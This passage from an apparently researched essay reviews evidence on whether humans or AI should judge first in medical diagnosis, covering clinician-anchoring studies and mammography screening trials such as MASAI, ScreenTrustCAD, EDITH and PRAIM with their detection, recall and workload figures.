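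Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case independently, but when it went second, the physician's answers were already in the conversation. The researchers checked 58 cases to see whether the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the AI went second and 3% when it went first. Agreement from an AI that has already received the physician's answer is weak evidence that the answer is right.

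In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) examined this effect in 21 configurations of eight AI models, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. When given a clinician's reasoning that omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. When given good clinical reasoning, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 points more often on average, though some of that gain came from models repeating a correct diagnosis the clinician had already listed.

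The models also repeated proposed next steps that medical experts had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of them, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting 11%. Accuracy recovered when the researchers told three of the newer models that the clinician was uncertain.

A simpler precaution is to have the AI complete and save its analysis before it receives the human's answer. This adds a little computing and no human labour. AI that reads mammograms usually works this way already, because it analyses the images without seeing a radiologist's opinion. The human's answer is more likely to influence a chatbot, because users tend to describe the problem and a proposed solution in the same message.

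### Knowing who read first and who is responsible

People may also treat a first opinion differently if they know it came from a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They could see the first reader's marks, which came from either an AI or one of five other radiologists. The researchers told them the source for a random half of the cases.

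The radiologists who read second corrected a first reader's mistake in 19.1% of cases when they knew who had made the marks and 13.6% when they did not. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was an AI. The radiologists were apparently more willing to challenge an AI than to challenge a colleague.

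That extra scrutiny mostly removed the AI's false alarms. It is less clear that it helped with missed cancers, which are harder to catch because nothing marks them. First readers, AI and human combined, missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader found it in only 20 of those. The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. Final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because this AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists did. The study had no second readers who worked without seeing the first opinion, so it cannot show whether independent readers would have found more of the missed cancers.

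In Liu and Wu (2026), *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, all 96 physicians diagnosed ten written cases before receiving advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but what they read about responsibility varied by group. Physicians who read that they were fully responsible for the result got 59.6% of the final diagnoses right, almost the same as the 59.2% in a control group. Those who read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6% right, although that drop could be due to chance. A fourth group, who were reminded of responsibility specifically when they disagreed with the AI, got 71.7% right.

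The groups had been about equally accurate before seeing the AI's advice, so the improvement came from how physicians handled disagreements with it. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 24 people and they faced no real liability. Liu and Wu also caution that people may start to ignore repeated prompts. Still, the result suggests that a prompt to stop and reconsider when the person and the AI disagree would be a cheap addition to second-reader designs. The veterinary radiologists could move past a disagreement without explaining it.

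### Does human input now lower accuracy?

Some researchers say the order hardly matters because the human should not be involved at all. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue in the *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, having physicians correct it will probably make care worse. They expect AI to reach that point soon in several kinds of medical reasoning, including diagnosis.

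Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises studies comparing AI with physicians. In one comparison, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of 302 of those cases. The essay acknowledges that most such studies use simulated cases and that a few recent ones found physicians did as well as AI or better. Two of its four authors have a financial interest in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs the company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

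In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, replied that physicians have to stay involved. He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He may be right about what patients want, but that does not answer the argument about accuracy.

The essay's broadest support comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

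In one set of experiments in their review, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%. People who saw the AI's answers reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. For bird photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

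The pattern has persisted with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. Only a small part of the data could be used for the second comparison, because the rest did not include the AI's performance on its own.

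This evidence counts strongly against letting a less accurate person overrule a more accurate AI, but it is much less informative about independent judgments. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so few of the experiments could test what happens when a person and an AI judge separately and someone else settles their disagreements.

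Everett and colleagues' trial does not show that human input lowers accuracy either. The AI alone had a higher average score than both groups of physicians (90% in the paper's abstract, 87% in its results), but the researchers graded only 30 of its answers, and the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence from other studies is clearer. In an earlier trial with the same cases, physicians using a language model did significantly worse than the model alone. In *RareLens* (2026), a study of rare diseases, physicians improved with AI assistance but did not match the model.

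Simple arithmetic shows when an independent human judgment can improve on a more accurate AI. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions with 75% accuracy, an AI does so with 90% accuracy, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 30% of cases, and those cases will include three-quarters of the AI's errors. But the AI will be right in 75% of the disagreements, so having an arbiter settle them improves on the AI alone only if the arbiter is right more than 75% of the time.

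If the AI's accuracy rises to 98%, disagreements fall only slightly, to 26% of cases. The AI is now right in 94% of them, so arbiters have to examine about 17 disputes to find one AI error, and have to be right more than 94% of the time to improve on the AI. Arbitration therefore costs almost as much as before but finds far fewer errors. Under these assumptions, an independent human judgment can still help find AI errors long after people should have lost the power to overrule the AI on their own.

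### Giving humans and AI separate tasks

Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher in medical AI, and the cardiologist Eric Topol propose dividing the work so that people and AI spend less time second-guessing each other. An experiment by Rajpurkar's team, in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, partly motivated the proposal. The AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists on a standard measure of accuracy, yet giving them its output did not improve their average performance, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The reason was automation neglect, the tendency to give AI output too little weight, which Agarwal, Moehring and two co-authors reported in 2023.

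RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three versions of the proposal. In the first, AI prepares the case, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images. In the second, the radiologist starts the diagnosis and AI handles complementary tasks such as drafting the report. In the third, AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

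The version in which the doctor goes first differs from a second-reader design. If the AI only writes the report, it offers no second opinion on the image. Separating the roles prevents doctors from copying the AI's diagnosis, but it also means that neither the doctor nor the AI can catch the other's mistakes.

Experimental support for dividing the work between people and AI is promising but limited. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned them separate parts of a task in advance, and these showed no statistically clear benefit. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour did better, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the experiments also differed in other ways. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, automating the cases in which the AI was confident also had a small advantage.

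The proposal is likely to appeal to organisations under cost pressure, because humans don't have to read the cases that AI handles alone. An organisation that divided cases this way would still need blind audits to check where the AI is reliable. Rajpurkar calls for pilot programmes that measure accuracy and patient outcomes and share their results openly. He has also suggested showing AI assistance only when clinicians are unsure. This would preserve some independent judgment, since clinicians have to consider a case before they know whether they are unsure about it.

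### What short experiments leave out

These experiments mostly measure how people respond to an AI over a few dozen cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance rather than outcomes for patients or health systems. Such studies can detect anchoring, but they cannot show whether a hospital would still require independent judgments a year later.

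These experiments also provide little evidence on whether people make less effort when they know an AI will check their work, as Athey and colleagues' model predicts. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who knew they would soon consult the AI scored 75% on their first answers, close to the 74% median for physicians working without AI in the earlier trial. This is slight evidence against the prediction, but the physicians were in a supervised one-hour session. People who see an AI agree with them hundreds of times may behave differently, particularly if its errors are rare. By contrast, half of the recommendations in Yan's study were misleading, and 39% of the women in the second-reader study had cancer, compared with well under 1% in ordinary screening.

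The lack of production targets is a more serious gap. Everett and colleagues told participants to put quality ahead of quantity, and the veterinary radiologists knew that their answers would not affect any animal's treatment. With no reason to hurry, people who saw the AI's output immediately may still have examined the whole image, which could explain why they saved little or no time. A radiologist with a quota could look mainly at the flagged areas. Requiring a provisional diagnosis would prevent this only if the radiologist made a real effort to reach one.

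The software in the Mars experiment would have made it easy for radiologists to put in only a token effort. It set every finding to "no" by default. Only about 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who changed nothing would have been 93% accurate, slightly better than either group in the experiment.

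## Mammography trials that replace or reduce human reading

Screening trials avoid some weaknesses of the short experiments. Radiologists read real mammograms for a year or more as part of their normal work, and researchers can later count many of the cancers that screening missed. The two most informative trials so far are Swedish. In MASAI, only one radiologist read most of the mammograms, and saw the AI's score from the start. In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists and the AI read the mammograms separately, and researchers calculated what would have happened with one radiologist fewer.

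### MASAI: fewer readers, who can see the AI's score

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the Transpara software scored each mammogram. Two people still read the 7.2% of mammograms that got the top score of 10, but only one person read the rest.

The remaining reader was only partly independent of the AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that radiologists could see the AI's overall suspicion score for each mammogram in their worklist and on the screen while they read. On mammograms with scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid these marks at first, and radiologists had instructions to finish reading before turning them on.

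The researchers deliberately showed readers the score to exploit the bias it would create. They expected readers to raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring mammograms, knowing that cancer was rare among them, and to miss fewer cancers on high-scoring ones. Second-reader designs are meant to prevent this influence.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 29% more with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. These totals include readings at consensus meetings, which were about equally common in both groups.

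The 44% is the reduction in readings, and nobody measured the hours saved. Lång and colleagues estimate that the reduction among the first 80,000 women would have saved one radiologist 4.6 months, assuming 50 readings an hour with or without AI. The actual saving would be smaller if radiologists slowed down because nobody else would check their work, and larger if they hurried through mammograms with low scores. If they hurried, they would also have been putting less effort into those readings.

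Low-scoring mammograms contained very few of the cancers that radiologists found. Among the first 80,000 women, the AI group's results were:

| AI score | Mammograms | Human readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One | 6 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | One | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 |

Radiologists found about one cancer for every 5,000 mammograms they read with AI risk scores of 1 to 7. Reading that many would take about 100 hours at 50 readings an hour. A manager looking for further savings would probably cut these readings first. But careful, independent readings might find more cancers, because radiologists who know that the AI score is low may search less thoroughly.

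The radiologists used their own judgment even on the mammograms the AI scored as most suspicious. They were instructed to recall women whose mammograms scored in roughly the top 1%, except for obvious false positives, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Hernström and colleagues credit such decisions with keeping false alarms down.

### Why MASAI did not prove a 12% fall in interval cancers

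The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading would miss more cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 in the control group (about 93 women).

The ratio between the two rates is 0.88, so ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, which is compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 41% of such trials.

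The trial established non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported reading is not worse than the old method by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers set that margin at 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20. The upper end of the confidence interval was 1.18, so AI-supported reading passed narrowly.

Lång and colleagues say they considered workload and interval cancers together when setting the margin, so it was partly a judgment about how much risk the saved labour was worth. At the control group's rate, 20% more interval cancers would mean about 35 extra cases per 100,000 women screened.

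The evidence that sensitivity rose is stronger. Sensitivity, here the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, increased from 73.8% to 80.5% (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity rose mostly because screening found 76 more cancers, while there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers.

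In total, doctors diagnosed about 65 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group. Random assignment should have made the groups similar, so many of the extra cancers were probably either caught early or would never have caused harm. The next screening round should help distinguish these explanations, because early detection would leave fewer cancers to find. The types of cancer give some reason for optimism. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small and without spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ (they had not invaded surrounding tissue), but none of the increase was in the lowest grade of the main in situ type.

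In The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, Jessie Gommers said that the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI, because at least one radiologist still reads each mammogram. The results do support replacing most second readings. They give little guidance on whether the remaining reader should judge before seeing the AI's output, because MASAI changed both the number of readers and what they could see, and it had no group in which a single radiologist read without seeing the AI's score.

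### ScreenTrustCAD: one radiologist and an independent AI

ScreenTrustCAD tested independent reading more directly. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial's results for 55,581 women at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm. Two radiologists and an AI system from Lunit each assessed every mammogram, and neither radiologist could see the other's opinion or the AI's. If any of the three found something suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case with full access to the AI's results and decided whether to recall the woman.

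The trial therefore removed no human readings. Every woman had all three readings, so the researchers could work out which cancers each combination of readers would have sent to discussion. Statisticians call this a paired design because it compares methods on the same women.

| Initial readers | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
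| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval 0% to 9%). The researchers would have accepted up to 15% fewer, a margin equal to the difference in sensitivity between the best and worst quarters of radiologists in an earlier study. For every 100,000 women screened, replacing one of the two radiologists with AI would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 discussions. Most of the saving would remain even if a discussion took five times as long as a reading.

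An operator might also conclude from these results that it would lose little by removing the last initial human reader. Adding a radiologist's reading to the AI's raises the number of cancers found from 246 to 261. At 50 readings an hour, finding those 15 extra cancers takes about 1,100 hours, or 74 hours each, not counting the extra discussions and nearly 700 extra recalls. The figure in the worked example was 9.3 hours per cancer, because that example assumed faster reading and an AI that missed more cancers. At the example's invented prices, an operator would keep the radiologist's reading only if it expected to bear more than about 22% of the harm.

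These calculations, like simulations of reader replacement, assume that radiologists would read just as carefully if AI replaced a colleague. The trial could not test this assumption.

The paired design also prevents a comparison of interval cancers. If the AI or either radiologist spotted a cancer and the discussion led to a recall, the woman received treatment. No separate group relied on one radiologist and AI, so the study could not count the cancers that would later have appeared in such a group.

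MASAI's 29% increase in detection was much larger than ScreenTrustCAD's 4%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that this may be because MASAI's radiologists had the AI's information while reading, or because the trials used different software. If the visible information was responsible, radiologists could miss some cancers when it is hidden. But ScreenTrustCAD compared AI with two experienced radiologists who worked independently, which may have been a harder standard to beat than MASAI's control group, where second readers could see the first reader's opinion. The women, hospitals and recall rules also differed, so comparing the two trials cannot show whether radiologists should see the AI's score.

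### What happens when humans overrule the AI

When AI replaces a human reader, its independent warning helps only if the people who settle disagreements act on it. In ScreenTrustCAD they rarely did. According to a follow-up analysis reported in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the radiologists recalled 4.6% of women after discussion when only the AI had flagged the mammogram, compared with 14.2% when only one radiologist had. Yet 22% of the women recalled after an AI warning had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a radiologist's warning.

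Combining these percentages gives about 10 cancers found for every 1,000 warnings from the AI alone and about 5 for every 1,000 from one radiologist alone. Warnings from the AI alone led to a recall a third as often as those from one radiologist, but to a cancer diagnosis twice as often. This suggests the radiologists trusted the AI too little, though the signs of cancer may also have been harder for a person to see when only the AI had noticed them.

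The trial may have made the AI's warnings look weaker than they would in practice. Dembrower and colleagues point out that radiologists discussing a case that only the AI had flagged knew that two colleagues had already found nothing suspicious. If AI had replaced one of those readers, only one colleague would have judged the mammogram normal.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) examined the same step in Britain, with longer follow-up. The researchers, some of whom worked for Google, ran Google's AI on old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. One arm used the decisions of the two original readers, and the other replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's. The first reader's decision was independent of the AI because the reader had made it years earlier. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then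 arbitrated 8,732 cases across both arms and could see the earlier opinions.

After arbitration, reading with AI had a sensitivity of 49.2% and a specificity of 96.8%, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% for two human readers. Reading with AI met the study's non-inferiority margin of 5 percentage points on both measures. Sensitivity looks low because the researchers included cancers diagnosed up to 39 months after the mammogram, many of which neither original reader had flagged.

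Before arbitration, the AI arm had a large advantage in flagging those later cancers. Arbitration removed most of it:

| When doctors found the cancer | Two humans: flagged before arbitration | Two humans: recalled after | Human and AI: flagged before arbitration | Human and AI: recalled after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Between screenings | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
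| At the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The arbiters overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer. Eighty of these cancers were found only later. But the AI had marked only the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women for whom the researchers knew the cancer's location.

The arbiters were also usually right when they overruled the AI. They rejected 2,307 of its 3,124 false recalls, and only about one correct recall for every 25 false ones. Over 90% of the cases they examined were negative, so recalling every woman the AI flagged would have led to many unnecessary tests.

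Better information might help arbiters keep more correct warnings. Most readers reported only "somewhat" trusting the AI, and many thought it unreliable when earlier mammograms were available, because it did not use them. Warren and colleagues suggest having the AI analyse earlier images and show its confidence in each suspicious area. They also mention sending cases straight to recall when the AI is very confident, which would prevent arbiters from dismissing correct warnings but remove another human check.

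Extra arbitration also offset some of the labour saved. Replacing the second reader with AI increased arbitrations from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the centre that arbitrated every proposed recall. The AI could not process 8.7% of women's mammograms, which would still need two human readers.

Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. Applying that assumption to their published counts gives a smaller saving, about a third at each centre. This is close to the 32% that Kelly and colleagues found when they simulated reader replacement on British records.

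### Does triage save more labour than reader replacement?

Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies, with about a million screenings, to compare ways of using AI. Overall, AI made almost no difference to the number of recalls or to the number of cancers found, which rose by 1% (confidence interval from a 4% fall to a 7% rise).

Triage looked better than reader replacement for saving labour. It kept detection about the same, reduced recalls by 11% and, in most studies, cut initial readings by 44% to 70%. Replacing a reader also kept detection about the same and halved initial readings, but arbitrations more than tripled in some studies. Sossavi and colleagues conclude that replacing a reader may simply move work to arbitration.

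Given these figures, a programme under pressure to cut costs could reasonably prefer triage. However, triage can leave some mammograms without a human reader, and the remaining readers may know the AI's score.

The evidence for triage is weaker than it appears from the pooled numbers. Apart from MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD, most of the studies were simulations on old records, which cannot show how radiologists would respond to a new system. Many triage studies also chose the AI's threshold to keep detection the same, so their finding of unchanged detection is partly a result of that choice. The workload comparison also wrongly lists a 21% fall in arbitration for one radiologist with AI in ScreenTrustCAD, when the trial's paper reports a 21% rise in cases sent to discussion.

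There are few prospective studies, and they differ too much to give a reliable combined estimate. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study of single reading with AI support. It reports an average increase in cancer detection of 13%, with a confidence interval from a 17% fall to a 55% rise. It advises against using the average because the studies were designed to answer different questions. A fairer comparison would test triage and reader replacement in the same programme.

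### EDITH: a direct test in Britain

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) is designed to do this. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported its public launch on 23 November 2026 and put its cost at £10 million. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), sets a target of 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres.

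EDITH assigns each clinic day at a centre to one of three arms, so all participants screened there that day have their mammograms read the same way. Every centre uses all three methods, which prevents differences between centres from distorting the comparison. The trial also randomly assigns each centre one of several approved AI products, so its results should depend less on a single company's software than MASAI's do.

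In the control arm, two human experts read each mammogram, as usual. In the reader-replacement arm, one expert reads it first, and the AI then serves as the second reader. If the expert and the AI disagree, the case goes to arbitration.

In the triage arm, the AI scores each mammogram first, and the human readers can see its result. One expert reads each mammogram that the AI rates as low risk, and two read each one that it rates as high risk. Disagreements go to arbitration, as do all mammograms with a very high AI score, whatever the readers think.

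The public description of the reader-replacement arm could easily give the wrong impression. EDITH's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that the AI looks for cancers the expert might have missed, which sounds like an addition to normal care, but according to the registry entry, the AI replaces the second reader. The information sheet does say that at least one expert will read each mammogram with AI, and that at least two people will make the final decisions about cancer detection. The second statement presumably applies to decisions to recall, because a mammogram needs only one human reader if that reader and the AI both classify it as normal.

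The trial has two main measures, cancer detection and recalls. The researchers want to know whether either use of AI finds at least 1 more cancer per 1,000 women than double reading, a difference they chose to match MASAI's early results. With about 220,000 women in each arm, that would mean detecting about 220 more cancers. They will accept up to 2 more recalls per 1,000 women, or about 440 in each AI arm.

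The detection target is more demanding than a non-inferiority test. If one expert with AI found the same number of cancers as two experts, that arm would miss the target, even though it needed far fewer human readings. The health service might still want to adopt it to save labour. That decision would depend heavily on EDITH's secondary measures, particularly cost and interval cancers.

The cost analysis is unusually detailed. Researchers will measure the resources needed to read mammograms with AI and compare what each of the three methods costs the health service. They will count readings, arbitrations and follow-up assessments to see whether extra work later offsets the savings at the first reading. They will also record how often the AI fails to process a mammogram.

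EDITH will also examine readers' behaviour, using measures including time on task, batch size, readers' experience and how many mammograms they read, along with the AI product and its threshold. These could show whether people read faster when the AI has already rated a mammogram as low risk, though GEMINI's results showed that a quick reading is not necessarily careless.

Comparing the two AI arms directly would provide some evidence on who should judge first, but it could not isolate the effect of order because the arms also differ in how many people read each mammogram and which cases go to arbitration. The registry entry describes planned comparisons of each AI arm with double reading but does not list a direct comparison of the two AI arms among the main analyses.

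The readers will have some experience with AI before the comparison begins. For a short period after a centre joins, two experts read as usual but may also consider the AI's result. According to the information sheet, this is partly to let them become familiar with it. This should reduce early mistakes, but the trial will also capture less of people's first reactions to the software.

According to the registry entry, written in November 2025, researchers planned to enrol women from 1 May 2026 until 30 November 2028. The entry gives 31 December 2028 as the completion date, with the wider project running until July 2029. The main analysis will take place before researchers have counted interval cancers, which they will do only after all the women have had another screening or more than three years of follow-up. If enrolment ends on schedule, the full count will have to wait until late 2031,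 so the health service could face pressure to decide on AI well before it has the full safety results.

### What may change after a trial

Radiologists' behaviour may have changed during MASAI's 20 months. Detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher across the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the AI better and come to trust it more as they saw the results of follow-up tests. The difference could also be due to chance. If trust did grow, it may have kept growing after the trial ended, and more trust may not always help. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of the AI's safety could lead radiologists to rely on it too much.

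MASAI also gave radiologists regular practice without AI. Before each reading session, they rolled a die to decide whether to read for the AI group or the control group, so they spent about half their sessions on ordinary double reading. EDITH's control days will provide similar practice. A programme that adopts AI for every woman would lose this practice, and neither trial can show how people would read after several years without practising unaided.

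Programmes can also drop features that the trials included. MASAI hid the AI's marks until the radiologist had finished reading, and it allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience to read alone. Both rules could become inconvenient when staff are short. A hospital could show the marks from the start, or let newer radiologists read alone, and still say that it used MASAI's method. The trial did not test versions without these rules, so the hospital could not use its results to estimate how many cancers would be missed because of the change.

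Screening programmes are adopting AI faster than long-term evidence is accumulating. Several Swedish regions have introduced AI-supported mammography, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI: Fewer missed cancer cases in breast cancer screening*. Capio Sankt Göran replaced one of its two readers with AI in June 2023, and Nicholls's *One AI, one radiologist* reports that attention there is now shifting to whether AI could be the only initial reader. ScreenTrustCAD's results make that option look attractive, but they came from a hospital where two radiologists were still reading every mammogram.

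New software versions create a further problem because radiologists may read differently if they trust a new version more. MASAI's researchers are keeping the trial's mammograms to test updated AI systems on them. These tests can show whether a new version detects more cancers, but not whether it changes how radiologists read.

EDITH's researchers also plan to develop a way to monitor AI after a national rollout. The monitoring would need to record whether each reader reached a judgment before seeing the AI's result, because counts of cancers and recalls alone would not be enough to detect a gradual loss of readers' independence.

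## How AI reading works in routine clinical use

Radiologists have more freedom in routine use than in a trial. They can decide when to open the AI software, and their managers can change its settings. Two screening programmes have published detailed results from routine use. In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists chose whether to use AI for each mammogram. In Denmark's Capital Region, the AI's score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

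### PRAIM: alerts after the judgment, labels before it

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* analyses 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists, from a pool of 119, read each mammogram. Each could use their usual viewing software or one from the company Vara that displayed AI results. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist submitted a report through Vara's software. For 59% of them, the other radiologist worked without AI.

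The Vara viewer's safety net showed an alert 2,233 times, for fewer than 1 in 100 women in the AI group. Each alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider a mammogram they had just called normal. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts. They then recalled 541 of those women and found cancer in 204.

About 38% of the women recalled after an alert had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. These 204 cancers were about an eighth of all cancers found in that group. PRAIM's researchers write that screening would have missed them without the alerts, but a second radiologist also read each mammogram and might have flagged some. The researchers do not yet know how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

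The safety net took little of the radiologists' time. They spent a median of 99 seconds on each safety-net mammogram, so reading 2,233 of them would take about 61 hours, or 18 minutes for each cancer found, not counting consensus meetings and follow-up tests. GEMINI's extra-reader design was much more demanding because its AI sent about one mammogram in eight back for review, while Vara set its threshold so that only about 1.5% could trigger an alert.

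A check this cheap could easily survive a budget review, but it saves no labour.

Any saving would have to come from Vara's other feature, which tagged 57% of mammograms as "normal". Radiologists could see this tag in the worklist before opening the images. For most women, then, a radiologist using the viewer could know the AI's classification before forming an opinion. A missing tag was also informative, since it meant the AI was not confident that the mammogram was normal.

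### Did the "normal" tag make radiologists less careful?

Radiologists using the Vara viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those the AI left unclassified. The worked example used 16 seconds for a deferential read and 30 seconds for an independent one. But deference may not explain the whole gap, because tagged mammograms are easier on average and radiologists would probably read many of them quickly without a tag.

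Telling the two explanations apart would require timing radiologists on the same kind of mammogram with the tag hidden. PRAIM's control group contained 107,164 mammograms that the AI had classified as normal, but the researchers could measure reading times only in the Vara viewer.

The decisions that radiologists made about these mammograms offer some indirect evidence:

| Mammograms the AI classified as normal | AI group | Control group |
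|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Led to a recall | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 mammograms | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists did not send fewer tagged mammograms to consensus meetings, which suggests that the tag did not make them much less suspicious. However, in many cases only one of the two readers could see the tag.

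The cancer counts are more worrying. If the AI group's radiologists had found cancers in tagged mammograms at the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 instead of 20. With so few cancers, chance could account for much of this difference. Radiologists who noticed something suspicious in a tagged mammogram may also have switched to their usual software to report it, which could have moved the cancer into the control group.

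### How radiologists switched the safety net off

Such switching was common enough to disrupt the study. Vara's viewer had a tab that listed only the tagged mammograms, so radiologists could read them quickly one after another. In feedback sessions, the researchers learned that some radiologists read this batch in Vara's viewer and then switched to their ordinary software for the rest.

The radiologists had practical reasons. For part of the study, the Vara viewer could not enlarge all four images of a mammogram at once, a feature that is useful in suspicious cases. Consensus meetings were also easier when everyone had marked the images in the same software.

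But radiologists who read outside the Vara viewer did not get its safety-net alerts. In the control group, 3,140 mammograms were suspicious enough to trigger an alert, and the radiologists reading them saw none. If they had called such mammograms normal as often as radiologists in the AI group did, about 1,800 alerts would have appeared. Some of these mammograms were read by radiologists who rarely used the viewer, and others went without a check because of a habit that made the work easier. A second-reader design can lose much of its protection this way even if no manager decides to remove it.

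A trial that required everyone to use one viewer would not have uncovered this behaviour. Observing ordinary practice shows how people use a tool, but makes it harder to measure its effect. The researchers had to abandon their planned analysis because radiologists had moved easy cases into the AI group and harder ones into the control group.

They ran simulations to find a method that could correct the imbalance. The one they chose gave the most weight to mammograms that had a similar chance of ending up in either group, given who read them and whether the AI had classified them as normal. The weighted results were:

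| Per 1,000 women screened | AI group | Control group | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7% to +30.8%) |
| Invasive cancers | 5.2 | 4.8 | +7.8% (−4.3% to +21.3%) |
| In situ cancers | 1.4 | 0.8 | +67.6% (+29.6% to +116.8%) |
| Recalls | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |

The correction changes the results considerably. In the raw data, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, a much smaller gap than after correction. The raw recall rate was clearly higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 women against 38.4.

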